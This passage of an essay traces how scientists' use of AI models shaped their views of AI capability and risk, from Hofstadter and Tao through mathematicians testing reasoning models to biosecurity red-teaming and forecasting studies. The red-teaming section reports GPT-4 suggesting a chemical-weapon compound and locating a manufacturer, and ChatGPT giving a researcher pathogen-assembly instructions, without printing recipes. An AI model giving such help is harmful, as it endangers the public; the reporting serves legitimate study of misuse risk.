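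Very little of Hofstadter's fear seems to have come from using a chatbot. When Kim asked what frightened him, he listed public milestones: Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, programs that beat the best Go players, and then programs that translated better, answered hard questions sensibly, and wrote poetry. He also mentioned an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that part of him regretted his life's work. The only ChatGPT output Hofstadter described was a false "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (when n = 1, the result is 4). He said he had seen this proof but did not say whether he had asked for it.

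When he did examine a model's output closely, he was scornful. The following month he wrote an essay for The Atlantic about a text GPT-4 had written in his voice, explaining why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". He was baffled that so many of his friends let chatbots do intellectual work for them, which suggests he didn't use them regularly himself. In the essay, he warned that people would trust confident nonsense until it undermined the idea of truth.

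His contempt for GPT-4's writing in the essay is consistent with his fear in the interview, because the fear was about later systems. He said in the interview that the systems still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people, but that this might change very soon.

Hofstadter's fear was also much older than the interview. In the post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the writer Gwern argues that Hofstadter had voiced such fears in private since at least 2014, while his published work stayed dismissive. Gwern cites a 2019 book by Hofstadter's former student Melanie Mitchell, who recounts him telling a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. In his June 2022 introduction to the Pinker debate, Aaronson also wrote that Hofstadter was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was terrified of how powerful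 later systems would become.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore seem to have made his fear more immediate and led him to express it in public, but they can't have created it. He was also less sure about extinction than the headlines implied. He thought it "certainly conceivable" that AI systems would destroy humanity, but he was at least as distressed about people becoming insignificant, which could happen even if nobody died and every system obeyed its instructions.

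### Terence Tao and the mediocre graduate student

Tao is the only one of the four who describes trying several models in turn on problems from his own field. He tested ChatGPT almost as soon as it came out and got what he later called "pretty silly results" on difficult mathematics. Its answers used the right words but had little depth. It was, however, good at turning a mathematical topic into a poem or a children's story.

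In March 2023, Terence Tao was invited to try an early version of GPT-4 and write about it for a collection of essays. (Some chemists also had early access, to look for ways that people might misuse the model.) In *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), he describes giving GPT-4 the first few pages of a new paper and getting half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk about it. He also used it to draft complicated documents and to answer vague queries that he would once have had to turn into careful web searches. A year earlier, Steven Pinker had written that nobody used GPT-3 for such work.

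GPT-4's mathematics was less reliable. Tao usually spotted hopeless arguments by their style, but GPT-4 could imitate an expert's answer so well that he had to read line by line to tell whether the argument had any merit. Even the nonsense often mentioned relevant ideas, though, and an expert could sometimes turn a failed argument into a correct one. Tao predicted that by 2026, AI combined with tools such as proof checkers and used properly would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research.

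A week later, Tao (2023) described another experiment on his blog. He had asked GPT-4 to act as a collaborator and suggest techniques, because models were still "quite terrible" at solving research problems directly. The results were only mildly promising. He already knew most of what it suggested, and some other suggestions were less relevant. A few times, it proposed a concept that turned out to matter but could not explain why.

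In the same discussion, a reader asked whether he had any thoughts on preventing an AI apocalypse. Tao replied by ranking the risks he expected in the near and medium term, here from smallest to largest:

1. AI systems malfunctioning on their own
2. people using AI incorrectly
3. social and economic disruption
4. a panic about AI that shuts down beneficial uses
5. malicious humans
6. malicious humans assisted by AI

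He ranked misuse as the greatest risk and put loss of control far below it, at the bottom of his list, after the risk that people would be too frightened of AI. He gave no probabilities, so it's unclear how large he thought any of these risks were. He didn't cite anything he had seen GPT-4 do in mathematics. His examples were spam and phishing, and he was then serving on a council of scientific advisers to the US president that was working on cyberattacks and disinformation.

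He did expect autonomous systems to become a problem "in future decades", and thought that defences built against human attackers would help to contain them. This is plausible for an AI system that breaks into computers from outside, as a criminal would, but less so for one whose owners have already given it their passwords.

Tao's opinion of the models' usefulness rose again in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first public reasoning model. He gave it a hard problem in complex analysis that he had worked through with GPT-4's help. In comments quoted by Simon Willison (2024), he wrote that o1 could reach a correct, well-written solution after many hints, but did not come up with the key ideas and made some serious mistakes. He compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and said earlier models had been closer to an incompetent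 one. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement might bring the models to the level of a competent graduate student.

The comparison spread widely, and Tao told The Atlantic that people had misunderstood it. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024) reproduces the October interview, in which he explains that the comparison covered only the tedious research tasks an assistant might do. In one session, o1 ignored his hint, tried something that failed, apologised, followed his instructions fairly well and then got stuck again. He said it could do the routine steps but was "very unimaginative". He was more patient with students because they learn from their mistakes, while a model started over in each new session.

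He was cheerful about what this meant for mathematics. Chess was still thriving long after computers had beaten the best players, he said, and AI would let mathematicians study thousands of fairly easy problems at once, such as the connections among about 4,000 algebraic equations in a project he had just started. He did not expect AI to have much success with the hardest open problems, and he believed frontier research would always need both humans and machines. The interviewer did not ask about catastrophic risk, so nothing in the conversation shows that he had changed the ranking he gave in 2023. His view of the models kept improving, and by March 2026 he was calling them "ready for primetime", according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*.

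### The four cases compared

| Scientist | Contact with the models | Judgment of capability | Judgment of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Played with GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, then worked at OpenAI | Rose sharply by 2022 | About 2% for extinction centrally caused by the AI race |
| Pinker | Relied on other people's tests of GPT-3 | Surprised, but still doubtful | No existential threat |
| Hofstadter | Questioned GPT-3 with a colleague, then mostly others' examples | Rose over two decades, fastest at the end | Terrified, with extinction "conceivable" |
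| Tao | Tried ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1 on mathematics | Rose with each model | Malfunctioning AI the smallest of six risks |

Scientists disagreed about capability partly because they chose different kinds of problems. Smith and Hofstadter wrote questions to trip the model up. Such questions produce errors far more often than ordinary work does, so they show only that the model can fail. Tao was looking for help, so he had reason to keep prompting after a bad answer and to value a good hint in the middle of a failed proof. His long conversations show what the model can do when an expert catches its mistakes.

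All four found the models more capable than they had once expected, or better than earlier ones. They reached very different judgments of risk, only partly because they disagreed about what AI could do. Pinker denied that an all-purpose superintelligence was a coherent idea. Aaronson and Hofstadter both expected AI to keep improving fast, but Aaronson was fairly hopeful and Hofstadter was in despair.

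None of them judged AI risk mainly by something that happened while he was using a model. Aaronson argued from human history and his own childhood, Pinker from a theory of intelligence, and Tao from known attacks by people. Hofstadter comes closest to having been alarmed by how capable AI turned out to be, but his surprises began with a chess computer in the 1990s, and most came from watching AI systems rather than using them.

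The cases of Tao and Hofstadter are weak evidence that habitual use leads scientists to dismiss AI risk. Tao, who used the models most, was among the least worried about losing control of them, and Hofstadter, who seems to have used them least in 2023, was the most frightened. But Hofstadter was afraid years before there was a chatbot to use, and Tao ranked the risks about three months after he was invited to try GPT-4, when he had barely had time to form a habit.

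## 2025 to early 2026: reasoning models become useful in research

In September 2024, Terence Tao thought that one or two more rounds of improvement might make reasoning models as useful as a competent graduate student. A year later, researchers were writing papers with steps supplied by a model, and some who had expected little of AI could say exactly when they changed their minds. Most of these changes of mind came before models began solving famous open problems in May 2026 and before prominent mathematicians began to warn of extinction later that year, so they are a fairly clean test of whether scientists who come to think AI more capable also come to think it more dangerous.

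### Ken Ono and the FrontierMath meeting

Ken Ono, a number theorist then at the University of Virginia, had done research for about 30 years and advised 35 PhD students. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalled being very sceptical that AI could help with mathematical research. Earlier versions of ChatGPT would rank 9.11 above 9.8.

In May 2025, Ono was a leader and judge at a weekend meeting in Berkeley, where about 30 mathematicians tried to write problems that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, couldn't solve. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, held the meeting to finish the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an OpenAI-funded collection of unpublished problems for testing AI. A problem's author earned $7,500 if o4-mini couldn't solve it, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

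On the first night, Ono gave o4-mini a problem that he said experts in his field would recognise as an open, PhD-level question. He watched it work for about ten minutes. It spent the first two on the relevant literature, tried a simpler version of the problem, then produced a correct solution with a cheeky remark that no citation was necessary. Early the next morning, he told the other participants that he had not been prepared for a model like this, saying, "That's what a scientist does. That's frightening."

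Seewoo Lee, one of the very few graduate students at the meeting, was much calmer. *What should we do as mathematicians with AI?* (Lee, 2025) calls the models "pretty good" but "not perfect". Lee had never used the paid versions before and thought web access explained part of their success, since they could "solve" some of the proposed problems by finding the right paper. Many other problems remained unsolved. On one number theory problem, ChatGPT could not find a way to start and congratulated the author. Most participants agreed that the models could not handle problems that needed genuinely new ideas.

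The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Scientific American also reports that the group found ten questions that o4-mini could not solve, and Lee was surprised that models could solve any of the finished problems. By August, GPT-5 had officially solved four of 48. The organisers had paid people to find problems that models would fail, so this low score is weak evidence of how a model would do on an ordinary research question. Ono had also watched a model solve a problem of his own, which is likely to leave a stronger impression than a score.

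Ono was depressed for the next two months. He wondered what future he had in science if a few keystrokes could produce his "bread and butter". The model had read all his papers, and his next paper would mostly depend on what he had been thinking about for 30 years. He took some comfort in the last 3–5% of the work on a theorem, which takes an elegant new argument or a calculation that a model can't look up. But he also wondered whether his career now consisted of finding problems where that was all he could contribute.

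He cheered up when he decided that most of a typical paper restates or frames what the field already knows. AI could take over much of that routine work and write some of the lemmas, and he could check the results. He took leave from his university and joined Axiom Math, a startup that develops software to verify proofs, where he has a salary and shares.

Ono gave this account of his recovery after joining the company, so his remarks from 2025 are better evidence of how the meeting affected him. His descriptions of the models have also become less flattering. In 2025, he said that in some ways they already outperformed most of the best graduate students in the world. In April 2026, he called them awesome librarians and "stochastic parrots" that make mistakes. He may have learned more about them, but his company sells verification and benefits if people think models are knowledgeable but unreliable.

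His opinion of AI's capabilities clearly rose at the meeting, and he told colleagues that it was a grave mistake to say that general AI would never come. But his worries in both interviews are about careers, scientists losing their skills, and people trusting a model too much because it sounds confident. Yang Hui He, another mathematician at the meeting, shared the last worry and called it "proof by intimidation". Neither man is quoted on misuse or loss of control.

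### What GPT-5 contributed to two papers

In 2022, Scott Aaronson thought it "extremely plausible" that models would be proving the lemmas in his papers within five years. Three years later, in September 2025, he announced in *The QMA Singularity* his first paper in which AI had supplied a key technical step.

Aaronson wrote the paper with Freek Witteveen of the Dutch research institute CWI. It is about QMA, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check a proof that the answer is yes. The check may reject a good proof. In June 2025, Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had found a way to reduce the chance of this to about 1/exp(exp(n)) for a problem of size n, which is doubly exponentially small. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no method that treats the checking procedure as a black box could do better.

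Aaronson and Witteveen's argument depended on a large matrix, E(θ), which changes as the parameter θ increases from 0 to 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix measure how much it stretches space in certain directions. The two needed to show that the largest eigenvalue of E(θ) could not start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 over a long range of θ.

Aaronson gave the problem to GPT-5 Thinking. After five minutes, it returned a confident answer that he could tell was wrong. He explained the mistake, and the model apologised and tried again. Within half an hour and after a few more rounds, it suggested looking at this function, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues:

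Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σᵢ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ))

An eigenvalue of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum, and an eigenvalue of 0.999 adds 1,000, so the sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue gets very close to 1. The sum is also a rational function of limited degree, so it can't rise and fall in arbitrary ways as θ changes. Using the sum therefore turned a hard question about eigenvalues into a question about a kind of function that mathematicians understand well. Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check that this worked.

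Readers argued about how impressive this was. Three recognised the function as a standard tool in other areas of mathematics, and Aaronson agreed that it should have been obvious to him and Witteveen. He thought they would have solved the problem themselves within a week or two. Another reader, Phillip Harris, then proposed a better function, det(I − E), which seemed to simplify the argument and solve one of the paper's open problems. But Aaronson said any working mathematician would see the value of a tool that fills in what "should've been" obvious.

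He concluded that GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't write a good research paper alone, but could help researchers get unstuck if they otherwise knew what they were doing. He had tried similar problems on the first reasoning models a year earlier, and the results were not nearly as good. But Sam Hopkins wrote in the comments that his own exchanges with chatbots usually went wrong and left him with arguments with errors that took a long time to find.

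Aaronson ended the post by saying that he should perhaps be grateful for tenure. He later explained that he was joking, and that if AI could do everything better than people, everyone would have "much bigger things to worry about" than academic careers. He didn't say what those things were, and he didn't revise his 2023 estimate of the risk of extinction from the AI race. He had little reason to revise it because of the lemma, since he already expected models to reach this point.

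Some younger readers took the career question more seriously. Alex Fischer wrote that worry about AI reducing the demand for theorists was a big factor in his switch from theoretical to experimental work for his PhD. Another commenter, who had just started a PhD, did not know what to make of the possibility that an AI system could do the whole thesis before they finished it.

The physicist Steve Hsu credits GPT-5 with a research idea rather than a step in a proof. In *How useful is AI for research?*, an article for The Spectator, Hsu (2026) writes that he first tested whether the model could understand a paper he wrote in 2014 on nonlinear quantum mechanics. In this kind of theory, the way a quantum state changes depends on the state itself. He judged the model's summary essentially perfect, then pushed the model to extend the work to relativistic quantum field theory.

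During that conversation, GPT-5 suggested using the Tomonaga-Schwinger formulation to make the conflict between relativity and nonlinear evolution precise. The formulation is a way of writing quantum field theory that does not single out any one observer's division of spacetime into space and time. GPT-5 also produced a set of equations, which Hsu developed into the core of a peer-reviewed paper. He describes it as the first published paper in theoretical physics whose main idea came from AI.

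Hsu's case is harder to assess than Aaronson's because a mathematician can check a formula in an afternoon, while physicists may disagree for years about whether a research direction was worth taking. Hsu says models also suggested sophisticated connections to distant fields that sent him on "wild goose chases". He compares working with them to having a brilliant but unreliable colleague.

Hsu now asks one instance of a model to produce a derivation and a second, told to be sceptical, to check it. As evidence that such checking helps, he cites work by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Leading models typically solved only one of the six problems alone, but solved five when the researchers had them verify and refine their answers. Hsu treats error as a practical problem that better methods can reduce. He does not discuss whether a model that gives physicists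 good ideas might be dangerous in other ways.

### Donald Knuth revises his opinion

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, published his reactions to two models almost three years apart. In April 2023, he came up with 20 questions for ChatGPT and asked a graduate student to submit them. Knuth (2023) posted the answers with his comments. He found the answers extremely impressive, "sometimes astonishingly so", and thought the writing was better than 99% of what people produce.

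But ChatGPT got facts wrong. It said that Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* had 51 chapters and an epilogue, when it has 77 chapters and no epilogue. It also described a letter by Winston Churchill that Knuth believed did not exist. He was struck by how credible the confident tone made such nonsense seem, and he praised a column by Gary Marcus on the "terrifying consequences" of these developments. But he wrote that the topic was "emphatically not for me", and decided to leave it to others and spend his own time on work that was "authentic and trustworthy".

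*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) begins with the words "Shock! Shock!" Knuth had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic reasoning model, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks.

The problem involves a cube of m × m × m points. From each point, a one-way road leads to the next point in each of the cube's three directions, and a road that would leave the cube returns on the opposite side. Knuth wanted a general rule for dividing all the roads into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once. When m is 3, there are 27 points and 81 roads, and each tour uses 27 roads. Knuth had solved that case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule.

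Stappers gave the problem to Claude and told it to record its progress after every attempt. Several early approaches failed. In its 25th exploration, it concluded that searching by computer could find individual solutions but not a general method. In its 30th, it noticed a pattern in an earlier solution, and the next exploration produced a rule that worked for odd values of m. This took about an hour. Stappers checked the rule for every odd number from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof that it always works.

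Stappers had to restart the session after random errors and keep reminding Claude to write up its progress. When he asked it to continue with even values of m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer run its own programs correctly, so he stopped. Knuth reports these problems but still calls the result a "dramatic advance" in automatic deduction and creative problem solving. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

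Knuth did not run the model himself in 2023 or 2026, so neither episode strictly counts as hands-on exposure. He changed his mind because of a result on his own problem, which he could check better than almost anyone. He studied it closely enough to show that Claude's rule was one of exactly 760 of the same kind. That may be a better basis for judging capability than months of casual use.

He reacted with joy, and he doesn't mention danger in the note. On his home page, *Recent News* (2026), he records three more surprises in May 2026, when GPT 5.4, coached by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, improved one of his older notes. The same page opens with a complaint that he is "drowning" because the rise of AI has brought him more reports of possible mistakes in his books than he can handle. He has temporarily stopped taking them. This is a small example of discipline risk, and more useful models could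 make it worse by helping more people find things to report.

### Two mathematicians who stayed unimpressed

Joel David Hamkins, a logician and philosopher of mathematics, had also tried the models and said in an interview on December 31, 2025 that he did not find them useful in his own work (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*). His tastes may be part of the reason. In the same interview, he said that he loves simple, clear arguments for surprising results and cares less about whether a result is new. A tool that occasionally produces a long new proof is less useful to him than to someone who badly needs a lemma.

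Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, had been experimenting with language models for three years when he wrote *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025). The models saved him time on computer code, diagrams and searches for relevant papers, but they did not help him prove things. He explained the difference by how easily he could check the output. He could run a program on a few known cases, but any line of a model's proof might be wrong. In one example, a model was dealing with the case where a number n was even and added in passing that n/2 was odd, which is false when n is a multiple of 4.

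Pixton (2026) repeated the exercise a year later in an updated *Large Language Models in Math*. By then he used models fairly often, but he didn't think they sped up his research by more than about 15%. The models had become good at "sanity checks", such as spotting a simple counterexample to a statement he was unsure about, but they still weren't much use for solving his problems. He once spent several days trying to repair three lemmas in a model's proof before replacing them with a better argument of his own.

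In his second document, Pixton fully accepts that models have solved important problems with little human help, and lists two favourites. He argues that these successes hide a low success rate on hard problems, and that his own questions, such as finding a good formula for something, are often too open-ended for a model. So a scientist can have a high opinion of what frontier models can do and still find them only slightly helpful in their own work. Anyone who asked Pixton only how much AI had helped his work would probably underestimate how capable he thinks it is.

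### The First Proof experiment

Individual accounts can't show how often models succeed, because people choose which conversations to write about. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *First Proof* by using ten questions from the research of 11 mathematicians. The mathematicians had already solved each question with a proof of about five pages or less but had never put the answer online, so a model could not find it by searching. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger projects. One was whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are only weakly connected to one another.

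In the group's own tests, the best public models struggled with many of the questions when they had one attempt each. The mathematicians deliberately gave no hints, though they expected hints to help. They published the questions in early February 2026 and gave anyone who wanted to try them about a week before the answers came out.

The results were hard to score. OpenAI (2026) submitted attempts at all ten problems and believed that at least five were probably correct. It at first thought its answer to a sixth, problem 2, was also right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, later estimated that language models had solved between six and eight, though there was no official grading, and quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt's remark that the good solutions sat among "an enormous amount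 of garbage". Scientific American's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* said that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

That verdict was soon out of date. For a second set of problems in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves, allowed no human help and had 30 mathematicians grade the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best system solved six of the ten problems, or perhaps seven if small gaps are allowed. The system combined ChatGPT with an "advisory council" of several chatbots that vetted or improved its answers.

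In October, the best system solved nine of the ten problems in a third set, which allowed solutions of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven without any such extra software, for a total of $36, and that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The problems were different each time, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the results improved while the allowed proofs got longer.

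Better models produced fewer wrong proofs, but the organisers still worried about credit and access. After the June round, Lauren Williams of Harvard complained in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that models reused earlier work without citing it. If a human did this, she said, "one might call it plagiarism". Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford was more concerned about money. Some systems had run up almost $1,000 in charges before giving a wrong answer, and he feared that mathematicians would need large grants to pay technology companies for access. In October, reviewers thought that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

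### Why the worry stopped at careers and errors

| Scientist | What the model did | Judgment of capability | Main worry expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ono | Solved his PhD-level problem | Rose sharply in a weekend | His career, lost skills and misplaced trust |
| Lee | Found papers and solved some problems | Good, but short of new ideas | Invented references and less artistic proofs |
| Aaronson | Suggested a key function | Rose, roughly as he had predicted | Only a joke about tenure |
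| Hsu | Suggested the idea for a paper | High, but unreliable | Costly errors |
| Knuth | Solved his open problem for odd m | Rose sharply in 2026 | False facts in 2023, too many reports in 2026 |
| Pixton | Helped with code and simple checks | Rose gradually | Time lost on bad proofs |

These scientists hardly mention misuse or loss of control. The closest they come is Aaronson's remark about bigger things to worry about and Knuth's praise in 2023 for Marcus's column. Knuth wrote that praise before the model that shocked him existed. When they describe being impressed by a model, none of them says it made human extinction seem more likely.

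Their silence about AI risk is weak evidence that they weren't worried. A note about tours of a cube wouldn't normally discuss extinction, and Physics Today asked Ono about skills, copyright and education, not catastrophe. Aaronson had certainly thought about the danger, since he had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, but someone who read only his post about QMA might not have guessed it. Some of the others may also have been more worried than they said.

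Still, these accounts count against the idea that surprise at a model's competence is enough to make someone alarmed about humanity. Ono and Knuth had both expected little, and each can name the model and the problem that changed his mind. Ono was then alarmed about his profession, and Knuth was delighted. Neither publicly asked what goals a more capable system might have or whether anyone could stop it. Some mathematicians, including Jacob Tsimerman and Timothy Gowers, did raise these questions later in 2026, but by then the models were stronger and the questions were also coming up among colleagues and in books and newspapers.

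The errors these scientists saw don't seem to have led them to dismiss AI risk either. Hsu and Pixton both give detailed examples of bad reasoning, but they use the examples to decide how to work with a model, not to argue that AI will never be dangerous.

When a model proves a lemma, it is easier to see what that means for a mathematician's career than for the risk of extinction. The model has done part of the mathematician's paid work, while a worry about extinction also requires an argument about the model's goals. Career concerns may explain why some of the students who wrote to Aaronson were uneasy while he could joke about tenure. One exception is Lee, a graduate student who planned to stay in mathematics even if AI solved a very hard open problem, partly because people would still want proofs with a human touch.

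Others were reassured more by what models could not yet do. For Ono, this was the last 3–5% of the work, and Hsu thought models made too many serious errors to be autonomous researchers. The First Proof results from October 2026 weaken that reassurance, since the best system solved nine research problems correctly without human help.

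## 2022 to 2026: biologists and chemists who test models for misuse

The mathematicians and physicists who found reasoning models useful in 2025 hardly mentioned misuse. But AI companies had paid some chemists and biologists to test for it by asking models for help with weapons and reporting the responses. The industry calls this work *red-teaming*.

Red-teamers see misuse risk more directly than mathematicians do, but they see only part of it. They learn what a model could contribute to an attack, and only in theory, because a virologist can't test instructions for a weapon by following them. Experts therefore have to judge whether a convincing answer would work in practice, and they often disagree.

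### The first testers of GPT-4

In 2022, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other specialists to test GPT-4 before its release. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, and most were paid about $100 an hour. One was Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester with an interest in AI and drug design. GPT-4 suggested to him a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it found a place to have the compound made.

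White thought GPT-4 would "equip everyone with a tool to do chemistry faster and more accurately", but also saw a significant risk that people would use it for dangerous chemistry. Both opinions were about the same ability, since a chemist developing a medicine also needs to find new compounds and someone to make them.

OpenAI drew a more cautious conclusion in the document it published on GPT-4's risks. It wrote that access to the model was not enough by itself to let someone produce a weapon, but that it could make obscure public information easier to find and understand. OpenAI's testers had put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours without any loss of accuracy.

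OpenAI used the findings to stop the public version from giving answers like the ones White got. He had therefore tested a more dangerous version than the public would use. A chemist who asked the same questions after the release would probably have got a refusal, and might have thought the warnings were exaggerated.

In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen capable of causing mass death, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. ChatGPT gave accurate instructions and told him which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. This was apparently the box that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector,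 carried into the White House that spring, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*.

The box showed officials that a professional could get the ingredients by following a chatbot's advice, but not that an amateur could have done the same or assembled them.

### A test of practical virology

As experts, White and Esvelt knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, so their experiences were hard to compare with anyone else's. In spring 2025, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio and several partners, including the Center for AI Safety and MIT's Media Lab, introduced a standard test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists helped write the questions and reviewed them. eWeek reports that the test had 322 questions covering fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people usually pick up in the lab and find hard to put into words.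 A typical task was to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong.

Chow reports in *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic* that virologists with doctoral-level training averaged only 22.1% on the questions in their own declared specialties, even though they could use the internet. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better than 94% of them.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology tests, ten times each. On the virology questions that didn't need images, the best score rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025. By then, o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists.

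Developers were still using these questions in late 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, uses a version with 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that require images. It cautions that the test measures practical knowledge of virology, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

Jasper Götting, who worked on the test at SecureBio, was shocked by o3's result. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggests that people may call this knowledge tacit because they can't keep so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them, while a model can. He had come to think that models could do something he had considered distinctively human. Still, he said, "I don't think we're super doomed yet," because society could put several imperfect defences in an attacker's way, such as having companies that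 sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order.

### What experts said would change their forecasts

Before o3's result came out, researchers asked biologists how much such a result would worry them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study, which is unusually useful here because the researchers asked about capability and risk separately and then connected the two.

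The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Among the experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity, and 17% only in laboratory biology. Most had doctorates. Participants estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do and several more about safeguards.

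| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. One test result would therefore have raised the median forecast fivefold, and safeguards could have offset most of a comparable increase.

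Most participants did not expect models to match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio tested o3 in April 2025, it had already matched that team, so these experts had underestimated AI by at least five years on a test in their own field.

The forecasts fit together only because the experts thought an early success unlikely. Suppose that one expert gave exactly the median answers. Her 0.3% is an average of her forecasts with and without the test result, weighted by how likely she thinks the result is:

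0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the probability that models match the team by early 2026, the date the question specified, and r is her forecast if they don't. Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 0.2. If she put q at 0.1, r would be about 0.17%. On learning that o3 had matched the team, she should drop the second possibility and move to 1.5%. (The medians of a whole group don't have to obey this equation exactly.)

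But these were answers to a hypothetical question. People may overestimate how much news would change their views, or may decide afterwards that the test was less important than they had thought. A later survey, which the institute ran alongside a laboratory trial, gives some reason to suspect that this happened.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants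 worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

Participants got goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions and no human help. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks imitate much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also had to measure liquids accurately and quantify RNA.

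Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, so the trial was too small to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the AI users' success rate ranges from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

People with AI seemed to make more partial progress. In the cell task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight.

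Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Because the researchers had assigned the groups at random, a selection effect probably doesn't explain the difference. Using the models seems to have lowered people's opinion of them, at least compared with not having access. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

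A scientist might have reacted differently. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't easily recognise these errors. Participants were also judging how useful AI was to them, and nobody asked them how dangerous it was. As Aaron Pixton's experience in mathematics shows, someone can find a model of little use and still think it very capable.

A study from the same month found much larger benefits for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not making full use of them.

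The two studies are compatible if AI can supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. Neither study tested experienced biologists in the lab, who might combine knowledge from AI with their own manual skill.

### How experts took the trial's results

Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would finish the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

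| Group | Median prediction without AI | Median prediction with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

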